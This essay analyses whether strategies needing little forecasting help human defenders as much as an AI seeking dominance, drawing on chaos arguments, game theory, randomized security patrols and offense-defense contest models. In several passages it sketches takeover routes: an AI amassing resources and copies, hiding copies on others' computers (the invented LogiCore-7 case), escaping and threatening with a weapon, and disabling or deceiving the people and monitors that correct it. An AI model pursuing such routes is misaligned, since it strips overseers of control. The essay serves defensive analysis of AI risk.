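# Whether strategies that need little prediction favor human defenders as much as an AI seeking dominance

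## What is a prediction-light strategy?

A prediction-light strategy is a plan that works across many possible futures and so needs no forecast of particular events. Such plans matter in the debate over whether an advanced AI system could take control of the world from humanity. Some skeptics hold that the world is too chaotic for any intelligence to plan a takeover, and their critics answer that a takeover would not need detailed forecasts. If an AI could succeed without them, could people also defend themselves without foreseeing the attack? And if so, do prediction-light strategies help both sides equally or favor one?

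The attacker in this question is an AI system, or many copies of one, trying to gain lasting dominance over humanity. The defenders are the people and institutions resisting it, together with any AI systems that work for them. The attacker needs a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. The lead might be in weapons, technology, wealth or control over computer systems. An ordinary lead is not enough, because rivals can still combine against whoever holds it.

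An AI could achieve dominance without killing everybody. Extinction is the death of every human being, whereas disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future. Extinction entails disempowerment, but disempowered people could also go on living, perhaps in some comfort, without a say in large decisions. A country that loses its power grid for a month and then restores it has suffered a disaster but has not been disempowered, because it still controls its future. The distinction affects what counts as a successful defense. A self-sufficient settlement on a remote island might carry the species through a catastrophe, but it would do little by itself to regain control of the rest of the world.

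### The chaos objection

A system is chaotic when small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially with time. Suppose a forecaster measures such a system with a starting error e, and the error multiplies by a factor g at every step. After n steps the error is e × gⁿ. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, and that happens after

n = log(E/e) / log(g)

steps. Because the starting error sits inside a logarithm, a forecaster who makes it a thousand times smaller does not get a forecast a thousand times longer. The improvement adds a fixed number of steps, and the next thousandfold improvement adds the same number again.

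*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) models pinball as a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks, each 2 centimeters in radius and 5 centimeters from its neighbors. If the ball strikes a disk slightly to one side of the expected spot, it meets the curved surface at a slightly different angle. Its outgoing direction is then off by twice that difference, and the gap between the expected and actual paths widens until the ball reaches the next disk. With these dimensions, the error grows by a factor of at least 2 × 5/2, or five, at each bounce.

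If a player can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter, the error is half a millimeter after one bounce, 2.5 millimeters after two, 12.5 after three and 62.5 after four, which is wider than the disk the ball was supposed to hit. With a thousand times the precision, the error does not exceed the disk's radius until the eighth bounce. Another thousandfold improvement reduces the starting error to about the width of an atom, but the error still reaches 2.4 centimeters after twelve bounces. More precision would not help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle implies that fixing the ball's position more tightly would make its velocity less certain, and the player would lose track of it after a similar number of bounces.

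Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, build a general argument on this kind of result. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics, and ask whether it would be bad at any tasks. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence which knew every force and every position in nature could calculate the entire future. That may be true given exact data, but nobody ever has exact data, and in a chaotic system approximate data allow even an approximate forecast only for a short time. Weather simulations have steadily improved at predicting the next few days, yet after about ten days they do worse than a guess from the historical averages for the same place. Even the best possible performance on tasks like this is poor, which limits how much extra intelligence can help.

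They think some human behavior probably belongs in the same class, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over long periods, but they say that how far chaos governs the brain as a whole is partly an unsolved question. They do not say that chaos makes intelligence useless. In simple chaotic systems, a forecaster can often predict the statistics of the motion without knowing what will happen on a given day. In messier systems, the statistics also drift unpredictably, so the forecaster cannot predict them either.

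AI Impacts, the research group that published both essays, also published a companion page, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). It retells a story that shows most clearly how chaos bears on takeover. An AI locked in a box says something to its keeper, which slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice with the next person. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending in tiny factories capable of killing everyone. Chaos rules out such a plan because some event in the chain will depend on something that no intelligence could have foreseen. But according to the same page, few people's worries about AI rest on stories like this one. A more serious question is how far an AI could exceed human skill at the things a takeover requires. On this, AI Impacts cites an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argue that greater intelligence is less of an advantage for long-range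 goals than for short-range ones.

### Replies to the objection

Critics, many of them readers who commented on the essays online, mostly accepted the physics but disputed the inference from limits on prediction to limits on skill. Heninger writes that without knowing what will happen "you cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well", yet the same essay explains how professional pinball players do perform consistently well. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and aim for a ramp that scores heavily and returns the ball to the flipper. The limit of twelve bounces is real, but it puts no comparable limit on the score, because good players keep the ball away from the disks, where the limit applies, as much as they can. Heninger concludes that people facing chaos work on their skills in the predictable places. His critics could agree and ask why an AI would not do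 the same.

Feedback is another way to manage with little prediction. A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees without forecasting the weather, by turning the heat up when the room is too cold and down when it is too warm. An upside-down pendulum stays upright if its pivot vibrates fast enough. A controller that acts a hundred times a second only needs a decent guess about the next hundredth of a second. AI Impacts points out that people can partly control even the weather through cloud seeding, provided they adjust their efforts every day as the uncertainties grow.

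Being able to correct mistakes can make a plan much more likely to succeed, even if the planner's forecasts get no better. Suppose a plan has ten steps and the planner foresees each one correctly nine times in ten. If a single wrong forecast ruins the plan, it succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If the planner can instead notice a failed step and retry it once at the same odds, each step succeeds 99 times in 100, and the whole plan succeeds about 90 percent of the time. This assumes that the planner is free to try again after a failure, which may not be true of an attacker whose first failed attempt gives it away. Feedback also requires continued contact with the thing being controlled, and it gets harder when other agents are making corrections in the opposite direction.

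A planner can also choose a route with no unpredictable step. *Hacking Pinball High Scores*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, lists dozens of ways to convince somebody that you hold the record on a pinball machine. You could pay a professional to play in your place, bribe the owner to edit the score table, steer the ball with magnets, or define the record so narrowly that nobody else qualifies. Some of these would fail in practice because owners refuse bribes and judges notice magnets, but none would fail because bouncing balls are chaotic, so proving that one route is closed doesn't rule out the others.

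Some critics added that the objection would also rule out things humans have already done. Chaos limits people too, yet they have reached the moon and learned to live in Antarctica. For chaos to stop a superintelligence where it did not stop people, humanity would have to have already exploited nearly all the predictable structure in the world. Nobody has shown that, and continued scientific progress counts against it.

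The opposite case can be overstated too. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win. The page argues that, likewise, the smarter an AI that steers the real world is, the harder its actions are to predict and the easier its success is to predict. That holds if superior skill gives as much control over the world as it does over a chess game. AI Impacts places chess between tic-tac-toe, which almost anyone can play perfectly, and pinball, where nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead. Much of the disagreement is about which of these games a takeover would most resemble, and a takeover presumably has parts that resemble each. Chaos defeats plans made of long chains of specific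 forecasts, but neither the pinball proof nor the replies to it can settle whether an AI could take over by another kind of plan.

### The definition and its neighbors

Here, a plan is a rule for acting that may respond to what the planner observes along the way. A plan is prediction-light with respect to a goal if it achieves the goal in nearly all possible futures, so that the planner does not have to know beforehand which one is coming. One way to check is to imagine giving the planner a false forecast of particular events. If the plan's chance of success hardly changes, the plan is prediction-light.

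A farmer's choice of crops shows the difference. Suppose that a field of rice yields ten tons in a wet summer and nothing in a dry one, while a mixture of crops yields six tons in either. A farmer who needs five tons to get through the winter can sow the mixture and ignore the forecast, but will harvest four tons less than rice would have yielded if the summer is wet. On average yield alone, rice is the better bet once the chance of a wet summer exceeds 60 percent, so a farmer with a trustworthy forecast of a wet summer might reasonably plant rice instead. The mixture also protects the farmer only within F. If locusts come and the farmer never considered them, the plan may fail even though no forecast was wrong.

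A prediction-light strategy still needs some model of the world, since a plan without one would amount to acting at random. The thermostat's rule relies on its designer knowing that turning up the heater warms the room; a thermostat wired backwards would keep heating a room that was already too hot. The farmer relies on knowing which crops survive drought. Both strategies depend on regularities that hold in nearly every future under consideration.

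Planning on aggregates still requires a forecast, but of a total instead of a single event. A fire insurer doesn't know which houses will burn next year, but it can estimate how many will and set its premiums accordingly. If the total changes, the business suffers. A prediction-light strategy also has to keep working when the frequencies shift. This difference matters a good deal when there is an opponent, because an arsonist, for example, can make last year's fire statistics worthless to the insurer.

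Improvisation also needs little forecasting, but an improviser decides what to do after the event, with whatever is at hand. A prediction-light strategy settles something in advance, such as which crops are planted or what a guard does when an alarm sounds. Improvisers often depend on such strategies. For example, an engineer who patches together a water supply after an earthquake uses pipes that somebody bought years earlier without a particular earthquake in mind.

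For an attacker, the standard example is gathering resources that are useful for almost any goal. An AI that accumulated money, computing power, access to other people's computer systems and running copies of itself would be better placed in nearly every future, and it could begin without foreseeing any election, war or invention. The defender's counterpart is stockpiling supplies that are useful in almost any emergency. Food, fuel, medicines, generators and spare parts for the grid help after a flood, during an epidemic or after a cyberattack, and the people who store them do not have to guess which will happen.

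The two examples are similar, but this does not show that the two sides are equally favored, because each example leaves a large part of the job undone. The attacker must at some point turn its resources into dominance, and doing so may require more specific knowledge of how people will react than gathering the resources did. The defender's stockpiles do not repel attackers. A warehouse full of generators can shorten the time hospitals go without power after an attack on the grid, but it will not prevent the attack.

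## If an attacker can do without forecasts, can a defender?

Defenders can borrow the reply to the chaos objection and argue that they do not need forecasts either. Written out, this parity argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attacker can succeed without forecasting particular events.
2. The reasons why it can do so are not special to attackers.
3. So defenders can also succeed without forecasting particular events.

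An attacker can gather useful resources, correct its mistakes and pick a route that has no unpredictable step. Human defenders can also gather resources and correct mistakes, but it is less clear that they can pick the route. The attacker decides where and when to attack and the defenders have to respond, which is why some people think defenders must cover every contingency. Defenders can still close some routes, for example by locking doors and disconnecting machines. For the argument to hold, defenders need only some way of managing without forecasts, and gathering resources and correcting mistakes seem to be enough.

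The argument is consistent only if "can succeed" has a weak meaning, that a lack of forecasts does not by itself prevent success. Humanity cannot both keep and lose control of its future, so one side's success is the other's failure. If an attacker had a plan that worked in nearly every possible future, including those in which people defend themselves sensibly, then no defensive plan could also work in nearly every future, and the conclusion would contradict the first premise. On the weaker reading, the argument shows that defenders also have strategies that need little prediction, but not that these strategies work as well as the attacker's.

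### What each side can guarantee

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, makes this difference exact. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose that each player has a finite list of moves and that they choose at the same time. A player can settle on a single move or use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Let L(p, q) be the defender's average loss when the defender mixes moves with probabilities p and the attacker with probabilities q. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem:

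min over p of [max over q of L(p, q)] = max over q of [min over p of L(p, q)] = v

On the left, the defender commits to p and the attacker then picks the most damaging reply. In the middle, the attacker commits to q and the defender then picks the best reply. The two expressions are equal, so the player who replies has no advantage. The defender has a mixed strategy that keeps the average loss at or below v whatever the attacker does, and the attacker has one that keeps it at or above v whatever the defender does. Neither player needs to guess the other's move to secure v, the guaranteed value of the game. But the theorem doesn't restrict the size of v, which could be excellent for one side and terrible for the other.

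In the simplest case, a guard protects two equally valuable buildings from a thief. Each person picks a building, and the thief succeeds if they pick different ones. If the guard picks by flipping a fair coin, the thief succeeds half the time, whichever building the thief picks. The thief can also secure those odds by flipping a coin, wherever the guard stands, so the guaranteed value is one half for each of them.

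With a third building and still only one guard, the guard can spend a third of the time at each, and the thief succeeds two times in three. More generally, suppose a defender has g guards for n equal targets, with at most one guard per target. If the defender places the guards at random, each target is guarded with probability g/n, so an attack on any of them succeeds with probability 1 − g/n. An attacker who picks a target at random has the same chance of success however the guards are arranged.

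| Targets | Guards | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 10% |

Nobody predicts anything in these games, yet the attacker's chances range from 10 to 90 percent. The attacker does well where there are many targets and few guards.

The guard's coin flip passes the test of the false forecast. Suppose somebody convinces the guard that the thief will come to the east building. If the guard still follows the coin, the thief succeeds half the time, whereas a guard who acts on the tip will lose every time to a thief who planted it. Greater intelligence doesn't help the thief either. Even a thief with a perfect model of the guard's mind would win only half the time, because the coin flip determines which building is guarded. This is encouraging for defenders who expect to face a better forecaster, but it holds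 only if the thief can't see how the coin lands.

Real targets are rarely equal in value. Suppose the east building holds three bags of gold and the west building holds one. A guard who chooses by flipping a fair coin loses 1.5 bags a night on average to a thief who always goes east. A guard who stands at the east building three nights in four loses only 0.75 bags on average, whether the thief goes east (3 × 1/4) or west (1 × 3/4). No guard can guarantee a smaller loss, because a thief who goes east one night in four gets 0.75 bags on average wherever the guard stands. The guard halves the loss without learning anything about the thief's plans, but has to know what the buildings contain. A guard who mixed up the two buildings would stand at the west one three nights in four and lose 2.25 bags on average to a thief who went east, more than with the fair coin.

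### Randomized patrols

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this idea since August 2007, according to *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008). They have too few officers to watch everything, and an attacker can study their habits. A program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes) chooses where they set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals their dog units patrol. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day and left it in place all day. They moved it in a fixed, repeating sequence, so anyone who worked out the sequence knew which roads would have no checkpoint the next day.

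Security experts at the airport first estimate how much each side would gain or lose from an attack on each target, with and without police there. An attacker's expected payoff at a target is the average of the payoffs with and without police, weighted by the probability that police are there. Assuming that the attacker will choose the target with the highest expected payoff, the program finds the best probabilities for the police and uses them to draw each day's schedule at random. A computer draws the schedule because people fall into patterns when they try to randomize. Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three roads, where roads A and B lead to valuable targets and C does not. The program might choose A and B 70 percent of the time and each of the other two pairs 15 percent of the time. An attacker would then meet a checkpoint 85 percent of the time on either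 A or B, and 30 percent of the time on C. The police can override a schedule, but the program warns them if they force a checkpoint it would rarely choose or forbid one it would often choose.

In models like this, called Stackelberg games, one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing a reply. *Who Let the Guards Out* (2024), a paper on patrol-planning software, describes the usual assumption as a worst case in which the intruder already knows everything about the patrol, and gives that as the reason for randomizing the schedule. The intruder may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the next draw. Taylor and colleagues argue that wide television and newspaper coverage did not weaken ARMOR, because it was designed for an attacker who had studied it.

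ARMOR's effect on real attacks is much harder to establish. In the model's own scoring, three dog units scheduled by ARMOR did better than six placed uniformly at random, but those scores rest on the same payoffs and assumptions that produced the schedule. Taylor and colleagues also report laboratory games in which volunteers, playing for money, tried to rob pirates of their treasure. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform randomization in every condition, from players who saw nothing of the defense to those who saw its probabilities perfectly. At the airport, seven stops in January 2009 turned up firearms. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints or what the old sequence would have caught, and Pita and colleagues say that earlier arrests did not come from a controlled experiment. Nobody can count any attacks that ARMOR deterred, either. Taylor and colleagues judge that switching it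 off on alternate days for comparison would be impractical at best and unethical at worst.

The police went on using ARMOR for ten years, and other agencies took up similar systems. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) lists schedules for air marshals on American flights and for Coast Guard boats in New York, Boston and Houston. The Coast Guard found that its patrols became less predictable, and it reported more illicit activity in port without adding any boats. *GUARD* (2025), a paper on testing such methods, adds the screening of more than 800 million American air passengers a year. These cases are good evidence that organizations can run a defense on random draws, but weaker evidence about how much harm the draws prevented. Much of the evidence also comes from the developers. Milind Tambe, who led the research, co-wrote the airport studies and *AI for Social Impact*.

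*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes one of these systems, a scheduler for ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, as the only one that had been truly evaluated in the field. The Metro has no barriers, so passengers can board without a ticket and risk meeting an inspector. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues ran a trial on one line over 21 weekdays in the summer of 2013 (*Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, 2014). Pairs of officers followed game-theoretic schedules on eleven days and uniformly random ones on ten, without knowing which kind they had. They caught significantly more fare evaders with the game-theoretic schedules, even though they could abandon an unpromising instruction and go somewhere they thought better. They did this eight times under the random schedules and never under the game-theoretic ones.

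The riders had too little time during the trial to work out the probabilities. Delle Fave and colleagues therefore regard the trial as a test of a maximin strategy, the kind von Neumann's theorem describes, which guarantees a value whatever the adversary has observed. But the trial compared two ways of randomizing, and fare evaders are mild opponents. A defense against takeover also may not get a second chance, as a patrol does when it misses a fare evader.

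Forecasts can still help a defender when the opponent has habits. Perrault and colleagues describe a system for wildlife rangers that learns from records of past patrols where poachers are likely to set snares. In an eight-month trial in Uganda, rangers visited 27 areas knowing nothing about individual poachers' plans beyond the system's ratings of high or low threat. They found ten times as many snares per kilometer walked in the high-threat areas as in the low-threat ones. A defender with good data can therefore do better than the guaranteed value. But a defender who departs from the guaranteed strategy to exploit an opponent's habits is exposed if the opponent was faking them. Defenders against AI also have no record of past takeovers from which to learn where the next attempt will come.

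### Where the zero-sum model fails

The guard game assumes that both players know every possible move. Suppose there are three equally valuable buildings, and the thief knows about all of them but the guard knows about only two. The guard flips a coin to choose which of the two to protect and expects the thief to succeed half the time. The thief goes to the third building and succeeds every time. If the guard had known about all three and chosen among them at random, the thief would have succeeded two times in three. The theorem still holds, but the guard applied it to the wrong game, just as the farmer's mixed crops were no protection against locusts. Unknown moves can hurt attackers too, since an intruder who does not know about an alarm will not plan around it. But an attacker that invents new weapons or finds unknown faults in software would have moves that no defender had listed.

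A defender may not know the payoffs even when the moves are known. *GUARD* reports that researchers still largely lack access to the target values in deployed security games. Many instead test their methods on games with randomly generated payoffs, which typically give the defender an unreasonable advantage. The odds in a made-up game are therefore poor estimates of the odds in a real conflict.

Unequal information can make the guaranteed value irrelevant. The robbery always succeeds if the thief can see where the guard is standing before choosing between the two buildings, and always fails if the guard can see the thief coming and get there in time. A thief whose informant is right about the guard's position nine times in ten will succeed nine times in ten. Neither side needs a long forecast to gain this kind of advantage. An AI that had broken into the computer that draws the patrol schedule,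 for example, could read tomorrow's result. So a defender who relies on randomness must also keep the draw secret, which may be difficult against an opponent that is good at breaking into computers.

The model also assumes that one side's loss is always the other's gain. ARMOR's designers could not assume this, because an attacker may still benefit from the publicity if the police catch him. Pita and colleagues use a small game to show how much can change when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. In each cell, the first number is the police's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

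| | Attacker plays C | Attacker plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Police play A** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Police play B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The police can guarantee themselves a payoff of at least 2 by playing A. Suppose instead that they commit publicly to flipping a coin between A and B. The attacker now expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so it plays D, and the police get 3.5 on average. That is more than A guarantees, but they get it only because they were right about what the attacker wanted. If they were wrong and the attacker played C, they would average 1.5, which is less than A guarantees.

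The commitment also has to be visible. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) raises the concern that attackers do not always observe the defender's strategy, in which case a model with simultaneous moves may fit better. This uncertainty can matter a good deal when the two sides share some interests, but not in a zero-sum game, where the defender's best strategy is the same either way.

Humanity and an AI attacker would probably share some losses. A war that destroyed power stations and chip factories would hurt an AI that depended on them, so each side might be able to deter the other or strike a bargain. Deterrence can leave both sides better off than the outcomes each could guarantee for itself, but it depends on what the opponent values and what it believes about the threat. The defenders would therefore have to predict how an unfamiliar mind responds to incentives, even though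 they would not have to forecast particular events.

### Correcting without forecasting

The guard and the thief each choose once, without seeing what the other does. Most conflicts last longer, and each side can observe what has happened and adjust. In an early trial on the Los Angeles Metro, for example, interruptions broke up four of five patrols. An officer would stop to write a citation and miss the next train, which made the rest of the schedule useless. Delle Fave and colleagues replaced the fixed schedule with a policy that gives an instruction for every combination of station and time. After a delay, an officer's phone shows the instruction for the current station and time. In simulations, as the chance of a delay at each step rose from zero to 25 percent, revenue fell by 75 percent when officers gave up after an interruption, but by less than 4 percent under the new policy. The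 planners had to allow for delays, but they did not have to predict any particular one.

A simple model shows why correction can take the place of forecasting. Suppose that some quantity has drifted away from its proper level, and that the deviation grows fivefold at every step, as the error did in the pinball game. Each step also brings a new disturbance of unpredictable size, up to some maximum d. If nobody intervenes, the deviation soon becomes enormous. Now add a controller that measures the deviation at the start of each step and removes 90 percent of it. The remaining tenth grows fivefold, so that

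new deviation = 5 × 0.1 × old deviation + disturbance.

The deviation halves at each step before the new disturbance arrives. If it starts below 2d, it stays at or below 2d, because halving 2d and adding a disturbance of d gives 2d again. The controller does this without forecasting any disturbance, and needs only an accurate measurement of the current deviation and enough strength to halve it.

The arrangement is vulnerable when something disables the controller. Starting from 2d, and with the worst disturbance each time, the deviation grows to 11d after one missed step, 56d after two and 281d after three. The system's recovery once the controller comes back depends on how much the controller can correct. If it can remove at most 100d in one step, it can still bring the deviation down after two missed steps, because 90 percent of 56d is well under 100d. After three, it removes 100d from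 281d, but the remaining 181d grows to 905d before the next correction, and the controller can never bring the deviation back down.

One reader made the same point in a comment under Heninger and Johnson's essay. Another reader had suggested that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because someone who knows such a system well enough can produce a large effect with a tiny push. The first reader replied that the push is much less effective if other agents are watching the system and correcting it in tighter feedback loops. Unless the push reliably disables them, they can cancel its effects with much less intelligence than planning it took. They can also base their decisions on randomness that the planner cannot influence, as the guard does with the coin, which makes it hard to build small interventions up into a large effect on them.

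This is probably the best argument that defenders can stop a plan they do not understand. A bank can freeze an unusual transfer without knowing what the money was for, and an engineer can disconnect a computer that is behaving strangely before anybody knows why. But an attacker who follows the same argument could go after the people and systems that make the corrections, by cutting their communications, falsifying what they see or taking over the machines they use, instead of setting off a long chain of events and hoping that nobody interrupts it. The comment also describes how an attacker could plant something in the system, which would then repair itself and keep correcting toward the attacker's goal. A copy of an AI running on somebody else's computers might do this.

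Both sides can use feedback, and when both do, the result depends on what each can do with it. For example, two machines might control the temperature of one room. The first is set to 20 degrees and the second to 26, and each heats or cools in proportion to how far the room is from its own setting. If they are equally strong, the room settles at 23 degrees. If the second is twice as strong, it settles at 24. Neither machine forecasts anything. How quickly each one reacts could also affect the result. If the second machine could also switch off the first, the room would settle at 26.

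## Must the defender cover every contingency?

A guard who knew about only two of three buildings lost every time to a thief who knew about the third. People defending humanity against an AI might always be in that guard's position, because a defender must block every route to a takeover while an attacker needs only one. If this claim, called the defender's burden, is right, a lack of forecasts hurts the defender much more than the attacker. An attacker who cannot tell which route will work can try one and see, but a defender who cannot predict the attacker's choice has to spend resources on blocking them all.

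The defender's burden is heaviest when a loss is permanent. A shopkeeper can leave some routes unguarded and tolerate a little theft. But disempowerment is lasting by definition, so the attacker would need to succeed only once, and the defenders would have to stop every attempt. If they stop each attempt with probability 0.99, they have only a 37 percent chance of stopping all of a hundred independent attempts. To raise that chance to 99 percent, they would have to stop each attempt with probability of about 0.9999.

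### The single domain theorem

In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) ask whether AI systems that reliably carry out their operators' intentions could protect the world from an AI capable of taking it over. They favor several imperfect layers of defense, because a threat gets through only if the gaps in every layer line up. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model.

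They illustrate it with an invented AI called LogiCore-7, which manages logistics and secretly pursues control over its network. It passes its safety tests and starts hiding copies of itself in other computers. Security monitors then detect unusual encrypted traffic, others detect its heavy use of computing power, and people disconnect it before it can go further. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, independently of one another, only one in a thousand would get past all three.

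Layers of defense help only if the attacker has to pass through them. Under what otto.barten and Martin call the single domain theorem, the whole defense fails if the attacker can win in even one domain that is sufficient for takeover. They imagine an AI that escapes from its training environment and persuades somebody to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction. It fires the weapon and threatens to do so again unless humanity obeys. If that were enough for a takeover, even the best defenses in other domains, such as vaccines, would not prevent it.

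The theorem is true almost by definition, because "sufficient for takeover" means that winning in that domain is enough. The argument therefore depends on whether any such domain exists. otto.barten and Martin offer candidates but no proof. They say it is unclear how strong an AI's abilities in one domain would have to be, but think making an extremely deadly biological weapon might plausibly qualify.

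### Is any single domain sufficient?

The weapon example already crosses several domains. The AI has to escape, win over a person, get into a guarded computer system and fire the weapon, and defenders could stop it at any of these steps. Even if it did all this, it would not have taken over unless governments gave in to its threat and kept obeying while they looked for a way to destroy the computers the AI runs on.

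Biology is a more serious candidate. The two writers estimate that biology now strongly favors attackers and that cybersecurity moderately favors them, though they call these ratings speculative. If that kind of advantage were enough for a takeover, somebody might already have taken over the world with a pathogen or a computer virus. That nobody has done so is weak evidence, since few people have tried and future weapons could be much worse. But an attacker who can do harm more easily than others can prevent it can't necessarily rule. A pathogen could kill billions of people and leave an AI without anybody to run the power stations and chip factories it depended on.

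That would no longer protect anyone if the AI already had machines to do the work. In one scenario that otto.barten and Martin describe, an AI makes itself useful throughout the economy and gains control of factories and robots before it strikes, perhaps with a tailored pathogen. The pathogen might then be enough, but only because the AI had already gained that control.

How much an attacker gains by breaking into computers depends on what the computers control. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, writes that many people consider the effects of cyberattacks so far small and reversible, although this may understate the value of spying. He adds that defenders can limit the damage in advance by keeping backups, manual controls and paper ballots, and by not connecting the nuclear arsenal to the open internet. Defenders therefore have some control over whether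 cyberattacks alone would be enough for a takeover. They could also lose this protection by removing manual controls, as in a self-driving car with no steering wheel, or by forgetting how to operate a system by hand.

Persuasion may be the best candidate for a skill that is enough by itself. People control the weapons, laboratories and computers, so an AI that could talk any official into anything would hardly need another skill. But whether AI can overcome strong convictions is an open question, as otto.barten and Martin say. The AI would also have to persuade many people with conflicting interests, some of whom would talk to each other.

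Their list of possible domains also includes long-term planning and the creation of new technology. An AI far better than humanity at inventing things might well be able to take over. But that skill would bring it weapons, software and money, so it is hardly a single domain in the way cybersecurity is. The theorem is most plausible when the domains are very broad, but then it is also less surprising.

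An essay by The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risk, gives another reason not to infer a takeover from success at something smaller. The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent that success. The essay argues that there is no single balance, because the resources needed depend on who is fighting and what the attacker wants. In its invented example, seizing half of a mountainous country takes three times the resources needed to prevent the seizure, while seizing the whole country takes only as much as preventing it, because the small population cannot defend everywhere. So a more ambitious goal is not always harder relative to the defense, but we still cannot infer an attacker's advantage at taking over from its advantage at stealing data or spreading disease.

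Nobody has shown whether any narrow domain is sufficient for takeover. The answer could change as AI systems run more of the economy, since an attacker would then have less left to take control of.

### Weakest-link and best-shot contests

The single domain theorem amounts to a claim that humanity is in a weakest-link contest, where the defender has to hold every target. The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the term "weakest link" in 1983 with the example of an island surrounded by dikes, where the sea floods everything if any one dike fails. If a takeover required control of computers, weapons, factories and people all together, humanity would instead be in a best-shot contest, where the defender has to hold only one target.

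A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each side has one unit of resources to divide among ten targets. If the attacker commits *a* to a target and the defender commits *d*, the attacker takes it with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*). The defender commits 0.1 to each target. An attacker who commits everything to one target takes it with probability 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. An attacker who commits 0.1 to each target has an independent 50 percent chance at each, which gives a 99.9 percent chance of taking at least one (1 − 0.5¹⁰) and a 0.1 percent chance of taking all ten (0.5¹⁰).

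| | Attacker concentrates on one target | Attacker spreads evenly |
|---|---|---|
| **One breach is enough** | 91% | 99.9% |
| **All ten targets must fall** | 0% | 0.1% |

Both rows use the same budgets and the same odds at each target. Only the condition for winning differs, and that change cuts the attacker's best chance from near certainty to one in a thousand. When one breach is enough, the defender would need about 14 times the attacker's budget for even odds against an attacker who spreads spending evenly across the targets. These figures are illustrations, not equilibria from the published models, in which each side also decides how much to spend.

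In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, found the equilibrium for a weakest-link contest in which the odds are the same at each target and each side's effort is subtracted from its payoff. They conclude that when there are many targets, the defender's expected payoff is zero even if the defender has an advantage at each one. Sometimes the defender surrenders without making any effort.

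Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, proved that this equilibrium is the only one. For ten targets, when both sides value success equally, their formulas imply that the defender gives up eight times in nine. The rest of the time, the defender outspends the attacker nine to one at every target. The defender then holds each target with probability 0.9, but holds all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Overall, the attacker wins about 96 percent of the time.

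The defender does better if more is at stake for the defender than for the attacker. Suppose that success is worth D to the defender and A to the attacker, and that there are n targets. If D is at least n − 1 times A, the defender always fights, and holds every target with probability

(D / (A + D))ⁿ

With ten targets, a defender who values success nine times as much as the attacker holds all of them only 35 percent of the time. If the defender values success 99 times as much, this rises to 90 percent. Lowering the cost of the defender's effort would also help, since halving it has the same effect on the contest as doubling the value the defender places on success.

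*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) studies contests without luck, in which whoever commits more force to a target always wins it. In a weakest-link contest, where the attacker needs to take only one target, the attacker strikes at most one, chosen at random. In one equilibrium, the defender picks a random level of force and applies that same level to every target. An attacker strong enough to take one target could then take any of them, so a second attack would use more force without improving the chance of success. With ten targets and equal stakes for both sides, the defender leaves every target undefended 90 percent of the time, and the attacker wins 95 percent of the time.

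In the best-shot contest, the two sides swap roles. The attacker must strike all ten targets to win, and chooses to try only one time in ten. The defender protects one randomly chosen target. The attacker wins 5 percent of the time.

Most real systems fall between the two, with several essential functions and some backups for each. Kovenock and Roberson measure a defender's exposure by counting each irreplaceable target as 1 and each group of m interchangeable targets as 1/m. Suppose a country has ten essential functions and both sides have equal stakes. With one facility for each function, its exposure is 10 and the attacker wins 95 percent of the time. A second facility for each function cuts the exposure to 5, but the attacker still wins 90 percent of the time. The country needs ten facilities for each function to reduce its exposure to 1 and the attacker's chance of winning to half. These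 figures leave out construction costs and assume that the facilities don't all share a weakness. Kovenock and Roberson (2015) find a similar pattern in networks where an attacker has to cut several connections at once. The attacker there strikes one random set of points that is just large enough to break the network apart.

People do not play these games exactly as the theory predicts. Kovenock and colleagues had 96 students play with four targets, where success was worth 200 tokens to the defender and either 40 or 80 to the attacker. When luck played a part, attackers with 40 tokens at stake won 51 percent of the time, close to the predicted 52, even though the defenders had five times as much at stake. These attackers' best strategy was to strike all four targets, but more than half the time they struck one or none. This seems to have lowered their earnings. When the players who spent most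 recklessly are left out, attackers who struck everywhere earned an average of 6.66 tokens against the defenses that players actually chose, while those who struck one target earned 3.83. Human attackers may therefore be less dangerous than the best attacker in the model. An AI that could run many copies of itself might find it easier to strike everywhere.

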